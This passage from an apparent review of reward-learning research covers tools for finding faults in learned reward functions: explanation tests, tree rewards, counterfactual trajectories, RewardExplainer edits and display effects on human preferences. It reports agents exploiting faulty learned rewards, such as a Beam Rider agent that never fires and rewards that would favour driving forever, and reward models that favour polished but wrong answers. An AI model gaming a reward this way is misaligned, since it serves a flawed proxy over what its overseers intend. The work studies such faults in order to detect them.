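| Person 5, dog 5 | −1 | −10 | −20 | −5 | −5 |

The data include only the first three kinds of trip. All three reward functions give those trips the same returns, so they have the same TAC, ranking plot and training loss. But a car trained on the first reward function would not stop for a dog alone, and a car trained on the second would not stop for a person alone. More trips through the same streets would not help distinguish the reward functions.

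### Testing which features a reward depends on

Mahmud and colleagues have a tester look for such faults by examining explanations of the reward. Their method, REVEALE, works in a loop:

1. The system starts from ranked pairs of trajectories and calculates how probable each possible reward function is, given those rankings.
2. The tester chooses some states from the trajectories as verification tests. The system can also pick them at random.
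3. For each test state, the system shows the reward under the most probable function and how much each feature influences it.
4. The tester accepts or rejects this explanation.
5. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct influences or compares the rejected explanation with one from another plausible reward function.
6. The system rules out reward functions that conflict with the feedback, selects the most probable one left, and repeats the tests until one passes them all.

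Suppose the system first selects the reward function that penalises only driving on when a person is ahead. The test state is a familiar situation, a car approaching a person with a dog. The explanation gives the dog an influence of 0, so the tester rejects it. The system then shows the explanation from the function with two penalties of 5, and the tester ranks it higher. From then on, any reward function must produce an explanation more similar to the preferred one than to the rejected one.

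This rules out the first function but not the second, which penalises only driving on at a dog. The second function's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the preferred explanation and 0.01 to the rejected one (1 would mean identical proportions), so the system may propose it next, and the tester would have to reject it too. In this example, two comparisons leave only the right function without the car ever having to meet a dog alone.

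A neural network has too many possible reward functions for the system to rule them out one by one. Instead, the system adds a term to the training loss for each comparison of explanations:

L = −log [ exp(−αD₁) / (exp(−αD₁) + exp(−αD₂)) ]

D₁ is the distance between the network's current explanation and the one the tester preferred, D₂ is the distance to the other explanation, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss but uses closeness to an explanation instead of return. The network therefore learns to match both the rankings and the tester's reasons.

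### Results on five small tasks

Mahmud and colleagues compared three ways to measure a feature's influence. The gradient is the change in reward when the feature increases slightly. A saliency map uses the gradient's size without its sign. LIME fits a weighted sum to the reward in nearby states and uses the weights.

Each of the five tasks had a feature that could make the learned reward go wrong. In WaterWorld, water was always in the same places during training, so the reward could depend on the place instead of the water. DogWalk was the driving example. LavaLand had no lava in its training data. In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tended to have more accidents. In CoinRush, coins and enemies had fixed colours during training, but these colours changed in the test.

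The baselines were two earlier methods that learn from ranked trajectories alone, BREX for weighted sums and T-REX for neural networks. These are the average rewards that agents earned in the test environments when the tester compared pairs of explanations:

| Task | Rankings alone | With gradients | With saliency maps | With LIME | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
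| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought agents close to the best possible result on every task except AVNav, where the worst result still improved from −24.0 to −4.7. The baselines had ranked their own training trajectories almost perfectly, so a list of discordant pairs from that data would have been nearly empty.

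In DogWalk, average reward was almost four times as bad with saliency maps as with rankings alone. This contradicts Mahmud and colleagues' conclusion that any of the three explanations improves on rankings. The maps made the result worse because they omit the sign of each effect. Consider a reward function that subtracts 15 for not stopping for a person and adds 5 for not stopping for a dog. It still penalises not stopping for the two together, so it ranks every trip in the data correctly. Its saliency map shows 15 and 5, the same as for a function that penalises both, so a tester could approve it without noticing that it rewards the car for not stopping for dogs.

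### The tester's work

Accuracy stopped improving after 64 comparisons of explanations for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. At half a minute per comparison, that would take 32 minutes for weighted sums and just over two hours for neural networks. This is a lot of work on top of ranking the trajectories, but more trajectories would not have replaced it, because BREX stopped improving at 128 trajectories and T-REX at 1,024.

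In theory, the method should need much less feedback. Each comparison of random explanations halves the set of possible weights on average, so seven comparisons should remove more than 99% of the set. But Mahmud and colleagues note that explanations may not be random in practice. They also prove that a single correct gradient from the tester is enough when the reward is a weighted sum. That gradient is the list of weights, though, so a tester who could supply it could have written the reward by hand.

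A wrong acceptance can also do lasting damage, because the system treats an accepted explanation as exactly correct. A weighted sum has the same gradient in every state, so one careless acceptance would fix the proportions of all the weights.

The paper reports no human testers. The results are averages over 60 runs, so 256 comparisons per run would mean more than 15,000 for a single task. A program presumably made these comparisons from the true reward. It's unclear how often a person would reject a bad explanation or accept one that looked reasonable. People would also need to understand the features, which is easier for "dog" than for the speed of a robot's third joint.

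An explanation of a nonlinear reward also describes only the area around one state. The feeding robot's faulty reward could pass every test in front of the face, because both it and the correct reward increase there as the spoon moves back. Their gradients differ only behind the head, and the data contain few states there, if any. Comparing a trajectory that ends at the mouth with one that ends behind the head would expose the fault immediately.

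More recent work tries to collect the missing information along with the preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to a preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". The system splits the predicted reward into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, then trains the matching part to account for the choice. If every large box in the data is red, the reason shows that size matters and colour doesn't. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy when such correlations change. The expert has to provide an extra sentence, but no one has to read an explanation of the reward.

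Another option is to change the situations the expert compares. *CRED* (2026) designs environments for its preference questions and was tested with people on tabletop and navigation tasks. In the driving example, a scene with a dog and no person would separate the two features directly.

### Rewards in the form of a tree

A decision tree sorts states with a series of questions, and each leaf at the bottom has its own reward. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) fitted such trees to preferences between simulated flights, using questions that each compare one named feature with a threshold. A leaf's reward is the average per-step value of the trajectories, weighted by how many steps each one spends in that leaf. For example, if a trajectory worth 0.9 per step spends 30 steps in a leaf and one worth 0.1 spends 10, the leaf's reward is 0.7.

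With this rule, a practitioner can trace any reward back to the trajectories that produced it. But the rule also gives credit to anything that good trajectories have in common, so a tree can make the same mistake as the car that learned to stop only for dogs, though a person may be able to see the mistake in a tree. The finished trees had about 20 leaves and performed broadly as well as neural networks. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) reports a similar result with preferences generated by a program and leaves studies with human experts to future work.

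Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, made a tree that can train in the same way as a neural network. Instead of a yes-or-no question, each node calculates a probability of sending the state left:

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b))

Here x is the list of inputs describing the state, w is a list of weights, b is an offset, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the decision sharper. The probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so training can adjust all the nodes together to lower the usual cross-entropy loss. For video games, each node first passes the image through a small filter.

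Suppose a tree has three nodes and four leaves, with rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 from left to right. The top node sends a state left with a probability of 0.9, the lower left node with 0.8, and the lower right node with 0.5. The state therefore reaches the four leaves with probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05. The tree can average the leaves' rewards, weighted by these probabilities, which gives 0.84, or use only the most likely leaf, which gives 1. Using a single leaf is easier to explain because the reward follows from two decisions.

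Kalra and Brown display a node differently depending on the input. If a state has only two numbers, they draw a heatmap with one number on each axis and the probability of going left as the colour. For images of handwritten digits, they switch each pixel on and off and colour it by how much the probability changes. They can also line up states from the most to the least likely to go left, so a reader can compare the two ends.

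### A missing boundary in CartPole

CartPole is a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A program generated preferences for trajectories with more steps in which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The trajectories came from an agent that acted at random, so the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave its range. Kalra and Brown trained a three-node tree on 2,000 of these preferences.

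The heatmaps showed that the tree sorted states mostly by the angle of the pole. None had a clear boundary at the ends of the track, although the cart's position was half of the program's criteria. An agent trained on the tree still earned the maximum score of 200 from the usual starting position, so watching it there would not have revealed the fault. When Kalra and Brown started the cart at the edge of the allowed range, the agent's score fell to about 8, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. They call this silent misalignment. A neural-network reward had the same fault, but they had to train an agent on it to find out. That agent scored about 21.

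A list of discordant pairs would have revealed the fault only if it included a clip of a cart outside the range with its pole upright. The heatmaps give the tester a reason to make that clip and ask the expert about it.

However, Kalra and Brown knew the true reward and expected the data to hide the importance of position. Someone without that knowledge could easily fail to notice that a boundary is missing. Kalra and Brown report no user test, so it isn't known how often a practitioner would notice.

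They found a stranger fault in Beam Rider, a shooting game, using an existing set of preferences. One node gave a reward of 1 to frames where the player seemed about to hit an enemy ship, but 0 to frames just after a hit. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy ship explodes and when the player loses a life, and the learned reward had apparently failed to distinguish the two. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. The neural-network reward led to the same behaviour, but nobody could diagnose the fault before training.

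A tree can also help explain a discordant pair already found. If each step's reward comes from a single leaf, the undiscounted return is the sum of each leaf's reward times the number of steps spent there, so the difference between two returns splits into one part per leaf. The four-number reward in Hungry-Thirsty is effectively a tree with four leaves. Under the bad reward, B, the drinking run's return was 90.25 higher than the eating run's. The drinking run gained 235 from being both hungry and thirsty less often and 168 from being only hungry more often, and lost about 313 in the other two states. This breakdown shows where the difference comes from but not which number is wrong, since the largest gain came from a number that is the same in the better reward, A.

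### What a readable reward costs

The table compares agents trained on tree rewards with agents trained on neural-network rewards. In the digit grids, each square contains a handwritten digit whose value is the true reward. For the two video games, the scores are averages of the middle half of the results, and each tree score comes from the better of two training variants.

| Task | Tree, average of leaves | Tree, single leaf | Neural network |
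|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start (out of 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Grid with digits 0–3 (% of best return) | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Grid with digits 0–9 (% of best return) | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The tree's lead in CartPole is weak evidence that it is better, because three of the ten agents trained on the neural-network reward seem to have forgotten what they had learned. On the digit grids, the tree loses at most a few percentage points when it averages its leaves. It loses far more on the video games, especially when it uses a single leaf, the version a person can follow. Kalra and Brown suspect that single-leaf rewards give the agent too little guidance during training.

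A readable tree can also create discordant pairs. With digits from 0 to 9, the tree misordered about 18% of unseen pairs when it took its output from a single leaf, compared with 9% when it averaged its leaves and 8% for the neural network. The tree had 15 nodes, and Kalra and Brown admit it was hard to tell how it sorted the digits. Bewley and colleagues could read trees with about 20 leaves because each node tested one named feature, whereas each node in Kalra and Brown's differentiable tree combines all the pixels.

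Neither kind of tree corrects a fault once someone has found it. A practitioner could change a leaf's reward by hand, much as participants changed weights in the Lunar Lander study. This might work for the Beam Rider leaf that gives successful hits a reward of 0, though the same leaf may also contain frames where the player loses a life. The CartPole tree has no leaf for a cart that has left the allowed range, so it needs new preferences between trajectories in which that happens.

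## Contrasting trajectories that show what a learned reward values

Using a readable tree means replacing the neural network, and agents trained on tree rewards did much worse on the video games. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) introduced Counterfactual Trajectory Explanations (CTEs), which keep the network and show how the reward changes when the behaviour changes. Each CTE shows part of a trajectory next to an altered version, with the average reward per step for both.

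In their driving example, a car that goes straight ahead gets a reward of 4, and an altered version that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. The 4 means little alone, but a viewer who compares the two rewards can guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, and can ask whether it should. A second pair, in which the car swerves away from the other lane, would help show which guess is right. If the reward fell to 2 again, swerving would be the likely cause.

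Both versions of the trajectory start in the same state and use only actions the agent could take, so the altered one could happen. Altering a single state might put the car somewhere it could never reach, and would miss behaviour that takes several steps. The two versions are equally long, so the one with the higher average reward has the higher undiscounted return.

### Six criteria for a useful pair

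Most alterations would teach a viewer very little, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria:

| Criterion | What scores well | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | Size of the gap between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar behaviour | Distance between the closest matching steps, by position, action and surroundings |
| Diversity | A pair unlike earlier ones | Differences in length and starting time, and whether the reward rises or falls |
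| State importance | A start where the choice of action matters | How strongly the trained agent favours some actions there |
| Realisticness | Behaviour that training on this reward would produce | Altered reward minus original reward |
| Sparsity | Short clips | Total length of both clips |

State importance uses entropy, which is low when the agent nearly always picks the same action. With four possible actions, entropy is 0.17 if the agent picks one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, and 1.39 if it picks all four equally often. The method should favour the first state. (The paper calls its measure negative entropy but prints the formula for entropy itself, which would favour the second.)

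The method rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted criteria, some of which conflict. Before rescaling, the swerving car has a validity of 2 but a realisticness of −2, because an agent trained on this reward would have little reason to swerve. An altered version with a reward of 6 would have the same validity and a realisticness of 2. That second kind of pair is more useful for finding faults because it shows behaviour that training would encourage. If the car had received its reward of 6 for driving on the pavement, the viewer would have found a discordant pair.

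### Searching for the altered version

The main search method, Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization, takes one state of the original trajectory as the starting point and repeats four steps:

1. It follows a sequence of actions it has already tried, favouring sequences that scored well or that it has rarely explored.
2. It adds one new action to the end.
3. It continues with random actions until the run ends, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step, and scores the resulting pair on the six criteria.
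4. It uses that score to update the estimated value of every action in the sequence.

After ten rounds, the search selects the action with the highest estimated value and starts again from the next state, until the run ends or stopping is the best choice. The method then cuts the original trajectory to the same length. It repeats this process from every state in the original and keeps the best pair. To save time, it ignores actions that the trained agent would almost never take.

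Wehner and colleagues compared this search with two simpler methods. Deviate and Continue departs from the original for three steps and then follows the trained agent's policy. The random baseline picks the starting point and the actions at random.

| | Monte Carlo search | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
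| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |

Clips of about three steps are quick to watch, but they can hide faults that depend on how reward adds up over time. With the bad reward B in Hungry-Thirsty, a pair of three-step clips at the food would show a higher reward for eating than for standing idle, as an expert would want, but the fault appears only over a long stay at the water.

### A neural network in place of the viewer

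The test used Emergency, a small grid representing a burning building. The agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and use a fire extinguisher, and the true reward is 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step at the extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues trained an agent on this reward and recorded 1,000 of its runs. They then fitted a learned reward to those runs, without any preference data. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and an agent against each other.

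The researchers also tested these explanations without human viewers, using a neural network instead. They gave it 46 hand-designed features of each clip, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the nearest person. They trained it on 800 pairs of clips to predict both clips' rewards and the difference between them, then tested it on 600 unseen pairs from all three methods.

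Networks trained on pairs from the Monte Carlo search predicted best. Those trained on pairs from Deviate and Continue did significantly worse (p < 0.001), and those trained on random pairs did far worse. Even the best predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they explained no more than 36% of the variance. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples and a noisy learned reward that often gave different values to similar situations.

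This result shows that the pairs contain information about the reward that carries over to new behaviour, but not that a person could extract it. At half a minute per pair, 800 pairs would take almost seven hours, and few people could keep track of 46 features. Because a person knows what a rescue is, they might need far fewer examples, or might assume that the reward function values rescues and overlook evidence that it doesn't.

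The results also depended on which model stood in for a person. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear model, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue beat the Monte Carlo search. Using a person instead could also change which explanations work best. Giving more weight to short clips barely helped the neural network, but the researchers warn against concluding that people wouldn't benefit from them.

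All three methods in the test produce pairs, so it isn't clear whether a pair is more informative than two unrelated clips with their rewards. The network only had to predict the learned reward, whereas a viewer would also have to decide whether that reward was right.

Proxy models have agreed better with people in studies that compared the two. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained models on the information that study participants would see. When one explanation helped the models significantly more than another, it also helped people more. Martin and Chen (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, found the same agreement in fraud detection, where neither the models nor the people in an earlier user study did better with explanations than without them.

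These results support using proxies to decide which explanations are worth testing with people. Chen and colleagues recommend this use but warn that a model's accuracy doesn't predict human accuracy. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), also considers it unrealistic for now to replace human evaluation with simulation, because factors such as cognitive biases affect people's decisions. Wehner and colleagues had no human results to check their proxy against and call for a user study.

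### Testing explanations by editing text

Researchers can use the same kind of contrast on reward models for language models, which take a prompt and a response and return a single number. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite responses along 15 preset attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then checked whether the reward model's preference between two responses flipped. In one example about school exams, making the higher-scoring advice vague lowered its reward but didn't flip the preference, while making it encourage cheating flipped it.

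A preset list can miss whatever its authors didn't think of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to write its own explanations, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". The reward model was a learned one that stayed fixed during this process:

1. GPT-4o, a large language model, writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model trains to imitate them.
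2. The smaller model proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. Another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
4. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if the addition raised the reward and the removal lowered it.
5. The smaller model trains to favour explanations that passed over those that didn't.

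For the explanation quoted above, the prompt asked why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response opened with a description of cattle, and adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scoring response already opened with a denial, and moving it to the end lowered the reward from 7.06 to 5.75. Both edits worked, but the first also made the answer clearer, because the original response had said, confusingly, that cattle have wings or the ability to fly. Some of the gain of 2.7 probably came from that added clarity.

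He and colleagues tested the method on 300 unseen pairs, with three explanations for each. These are the results for one of three reward models, with the smallest of the explainers:

| Source of the explanations | Both edits worked | Judge picked the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes from Jiang and colleagues | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before training on edits | 32.3% | 73.6% |
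| RewardExplainer after training on edits | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Training on the edits clearly helped. The pattern was similar for the other two reward models, where the best explainers reached 41.4% and 45.3%. But more than half of the explanations still failed at least one edit. And an edit counts as a success however little the reward moves, so about a quarter of explanations would pass if edits moved the reward up or down at random.

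The 91.6% is weaker evidence. The judge, another language model, picked the response that better fitted an explanation. But RewardExplainer has access to which response scored higher when it writes the explanation. It could write "uses bullet points", and the judge would pick the right response even if bullet points had no effect on the reward.

The study had no human participants. Language models wrote the first explanations, edited the responses and judged the results. The researchers say they reviewed the AI-assisted material by hand but give no figures from that review. As with CTEs, it isn't known whether the explanations help anyone understand a reward model.

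### How an edited text differs from an altered trajectory

A response is a kind of trajectory in which the prompt is the starting state and each word is an action. An edited response starts from the same state but takes different actions, like the altered half of a CTE. The main difference is that an editor can change one sentence and keep the rest, while an agent that takes a different step in the burning building ends up somewhere else, so its later steps may have to change too.

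Edits can therefore be more precise, provided they change only the intended feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models often change other things too, such as typos, tone and length. Suppose a sloppy negative film review has a reward of 1. A language model makes it positive and corrects the typos, which raises the reward to 4. A simple comparison would attribute all 3 points to the positive sentiment. *RATE* has the model rewrite the positive version back to negative. If the typos stay corrected and the reward is now 3, the sentiment accounts for only 1 point. This works on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the sentiment.

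RewardExplainer first finds the phrases that show the behaviour, then keeps its edits close to them, without a second rewrite. Two language models rated these edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, but one of the models had also made the edits.

A CTE shows two clips and leaves the viewer to work out which difference between them matters. RewardExplainer describes the difference in words, which is easier to read, but a viewer who accepts that description may never look for another cause.

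### Noticing the disagreement

A ranking plot shows where the reward function ranks trajectories differently from the expert. CTEs and RewardExplainer instead describe what raises or lowers the reward. They need no expert ranking, so they can cover behaviour that nobody has judged, but the viewer has to notice any disagreement.

One of He and colleagues' examples shows how easy that is to miss. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One response reaches 24 after several lines of faulty algebra and gets a reward of 4.81. The other gives 4 with no working and gets 2.39. According to RewardExplainer, the first scores higher because it explains the solution step by step, restates the equation and simplifies each step. All three explanations passed both edits, so they may well describe the reward model accurately. But none of them mentions that both answers are wrong,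 and a viewer who didn't do the algebra could easily approve of a reward for clear working. If an expert had rated the two responses equally bad, this would have counted as a mismatch with the reward model and lowered TAC.

RewardExplainer does use preferences when it searches for biases. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagrees with the dataset's preference label, which the paper describes as human, and if both edits work. From 50 pairs for one reward model, He and colleagues found six possible biases, including padding and polished language. They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. The model's score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

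A CTE display could also record disagreements if it hid the two rewards until the viewer had chosen the better clip. Each choice would then provide a judged pair that could be used to calculate TAC. Because the search favours large differences in reward, any discordant pair would probably be serious, but the resulting TAC wouldn't be comparable with a score from an ordinary sample of trajectories.

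## When the display changes the preferences

Hiding the rewards until a viewer has chosen the better clip helps only if seeing them would change the choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices matched a score much more often when it appeared next to the clips. TAC and the ranking plot treat the expert's preferences as a fixed reference. If a display shifts those preferences, measured agreement can rise even though the reward function hasn't changed.

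The two studies of eleven practitioners couldn't run into this problem, because the researchers had settled the expert's preferences beforehand.

### Two accounts of a preference

The Bradley-Terry formula compares the sums of rewards within two clips. The sum for one clip is its partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people judge something else: how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. They call this regret. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a clip is:

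regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

V\* is the highest return an agent can still collect from a given state.

Both papers tested people on a delivery game with a hand-written reward. A van moves around a grid and gets −1 for each move on ordinary road. A coin adds 1, reaching the destination gives 50, and hitting a sheep gives −50. Reaching the destination or hitting a sheep ends the run. In this invented pair, the van starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible return is 45:

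| Clip | Partial return | Best return afterwards | Best total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three moves towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| B: three moves away from it, ending on a coin | −2 | 42 | 40 | 5 |

B's partial return is higher by 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person will pick B. A's regret is lower by 5, so the same formula, using regret instead of return, gives a probability of 0.99 that they will pick A. Most people would presumably pick A, because B goes the wrong way for a single coin.

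In a more dramatic example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the second car's reward, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

When outcomes aren't random, the two accounts always agree on complete runs from the same starting state, because no reward is left to collect at the end. They can disagree on short clips, such as the one-second clips in the groupwise system. They can also disagree when outcomes are random, because regret then depends on the expected result of each action. For example, a lottery ticket that costs 2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 1,000 loses 1 on average. A clip in which the ticket wins has a partial return of 998, but its regret is still 1.

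In the 2026 experiments without chance, regret matched people's ordinary choices better than partial return did. One control group's choices matched regret 68.8% of the time and partial return 53.7%. The researchers calculated partial return from the game's reward function, which the participants had learned, so the reward was correct. Yet its TAC on those clips would have been about 0.07 without ties, and perhaps a few tenths higher if ties counted as mismatches. A practitioner who saw that score could easily have rejected the reward.

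### Three ways to influence a choice

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit either partial return or regret. Participants learned the game by playing it, then chose between pairs of clips, each at most three moves long.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, labelled as its score. Another 43 saw each clip's regret, labelled as its opportunity cost, along with the two best possible scores used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.

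In the second experiment, the researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and another ten to calculate regret, and had them practise with feedback. They then asked the participants which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score". Answering these questions requires a calculation, so the results partly reflect how well people had learned to do it. In a follow-up, other participants had the same training but then judged clips from a different game involving a spaceship.

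The third experiment changed only the question. Nine people in the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", to encourage them to judge by partial return, and nine more chose the one that "reflects better decision-making", to encourage them to judge by regret.

| Change | Account | Choices matched in control group | Choices matched with the change | Learned reward |
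|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Different question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
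| Different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing people the partial return made their choices agree with it 27 percentage points more often. Ignoring ties, the same reward function's TAC would have risen from −0.03 to 0.51.

Some of that increase may come from the choice of clips. The groups in the first experiment judged different pairs, and a second round of data collection added pairs in which one clip ended early. These early-ending pairs often had an obvious winner, and they made up 46% of the pairs for the group that saw partial returns but only 21% for the control group. It isn't clear whether the percentages in the table include them. The researchers also lost the records of the participants they had excluded from this experiment, so the number excluded is unknown. The training experiment is better evidence on both counts. All its groups judged the same 500 pairs,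 and agreement with partial return rose by 22 points.

The question's effect is much less certain. The 10-point increase for partial return was statistically significant, but the test treated the choices as independent even though only nine people made them. Two people who followed the score every time instead of half the time would account for the whole increase. The researchers had also excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing checks of attention or understanding.

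Wording can have unintended effects too. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though not significantly. The researchers wrote another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider both what happened and what the van could still earn, but the only significant shift in choices was towards regret.

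The researchers say they want to change how people express their preferences, not what those people want. The two were easy to keep separate in the experiments because everyone had learned the same reward function. With a real expert, it would be hard to tell which had changed. People can also follow a rule they don't fully accept. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants who had learned to choose by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those who had learned to choose by regret rated theirs at 6.3.

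### Effects on the learned reward

The researchers fitted a reward function to each group's choices and found the best policy for it. They then counted how often that policy scored close to the maximum under the game's own reward. The changes usually helped, but training people to use partial return made the results worse.

The likely reason is that sums over clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward. Adding 2 to the reward for each move raises the partial return of every three-move clip by 6, so the predicted choices stay the same. But it also changes the reward for an ordinary move from −1 to 1, so an agent would do best to drive around forever. Comparisons in which one clip ends early can expose the error. The 500 pairs included 72 of these, but apparently too few in which the van reached its destination. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, labelled by a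 program, good policies became more common. People's choices can therefore fit the algorithm's assumption more closely and still produce a worse reward function.

In the spaceship game, training people to use regret improved the learned reward even though their choices matched regret no better than the control group's. This suggests that the quality of the learned reward depends on more than how well the choices match the intended account, and that some of the differences in quality may be noise.

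A practitioner may also misread a learned reward. If an algorithm assumes that people judged by partial return when they judged by regret, it learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). In the delivery example, the three moves in A would each get 0, and those in B would get −2, −2 and −1. An agent could drive well with these numbers, but a practitioner who expected a reward of −1 for every move might mistake the zeros for an error.

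### Labellers who went against the score

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) showed people returns for a different purpose, as a tiebreaker between clips. Their method starts with an existing reward, which may be hand-written, and learns a correction from preferences. Five volunteers watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window and pressed an arrow key to choose the better one. Each clip's cumulative return appeared above it.

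The paper illustrates one comparison and reports that most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return in comparisons of this kind. Its explanation is that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. This is weak evidence that people don't simply choose the clip with the higher displayed return. The budget was 400 comparisons, and the paper doesn't report how many went against the return. "Most" could mean three of the five labellers, and no group compared clips without seeing the returns. The learned rewards led to faster training than a standard method, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the display.

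The result is compatible with the delivery experiment, where about a quarter of choices still went against the displayed score or couldn't be predicted from it. Participants there had also learned that the goal of the game was a high score, while the volunteers may have had their own idea of a good way to open a window.

The tiebreaker could still influence close decisions. Cao and colleagues asked the volunteers to avoid ties and gave them the return for pairs they found hard to judge. For those pairs, the label may repeat the displayed reward's ranking. If a practitioner later used these labels to calculate that reward's TAC, some of the agreement would come from the display.

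### What a discordant pair can mean

A discordant pair may mean that the reward is wrong, but the expert may also have made a mistake, and mistakes can badly harm training. In simulations without people, Cao and colleagues randomly flipped labels for a task in which a robot presses a button. A standard method succeeded 16% of the time with 10% of the labels flipped, and 2% of the time with 15% flipped. Starting from a hand-written reward raised these rates to 99% and 46%.

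Another possibility is that the expert's preference and the reward function's ranking are based on different things. In the delivery example, the expert prefers A because the van is closer to its destination, which partial return does not count. A practitioner could test for this by continuing both clips to the end with the best available driving. The total returns would then be 45 for A and 40 for B, and the disagreement would disappear without any change to the reward.

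The expert may also have no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies research on "non-attitudes", answers people give without having a settled opinion. Such answers don't stay consistent over time or predict behaviour, and even well-informed people give them about questions they haven't considered. According to the paper, people probably do have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. Non-attitudes are more likely on ambiguous questions and those that depend on values, such as how much discomfort a passenger should accept for a faster trip.

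An expert who sees the reward function's ranking may change a preference for a good reason, such as noticing a late collision they had missed, or they may defer to the number because it looks objective. The delivery experiment can't separate these reasons, because every number came from the correct reward and following it was usually sensible. But a practitioner with a discordant pair doesn't yet know whether the reward is correct. A useful experiment would show some participants returns from a faulty reward and count how many preferences moved towards it.

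### Labelling before the display

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest procedure is probably for the expert to judge all the pairs before seeing any returns. The practitioner would calculate TAC from those first answers and store later revisions separately, with a reason for each. The delivery experiment supports hiding the numbers at first, but it didn't test the rest of this procedure.

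Rechecking only the discordant pairs would bias the score. Suppose a reward function agrees with the expert's real preferences on 80 of 100 pairs, so its true TAC is 0.6, and the expert mislabels one pair in ten at random:

| Labels used | Concordant | Discordant | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| First answers, with ten mistakes | 74 | 26 | 0.48 |
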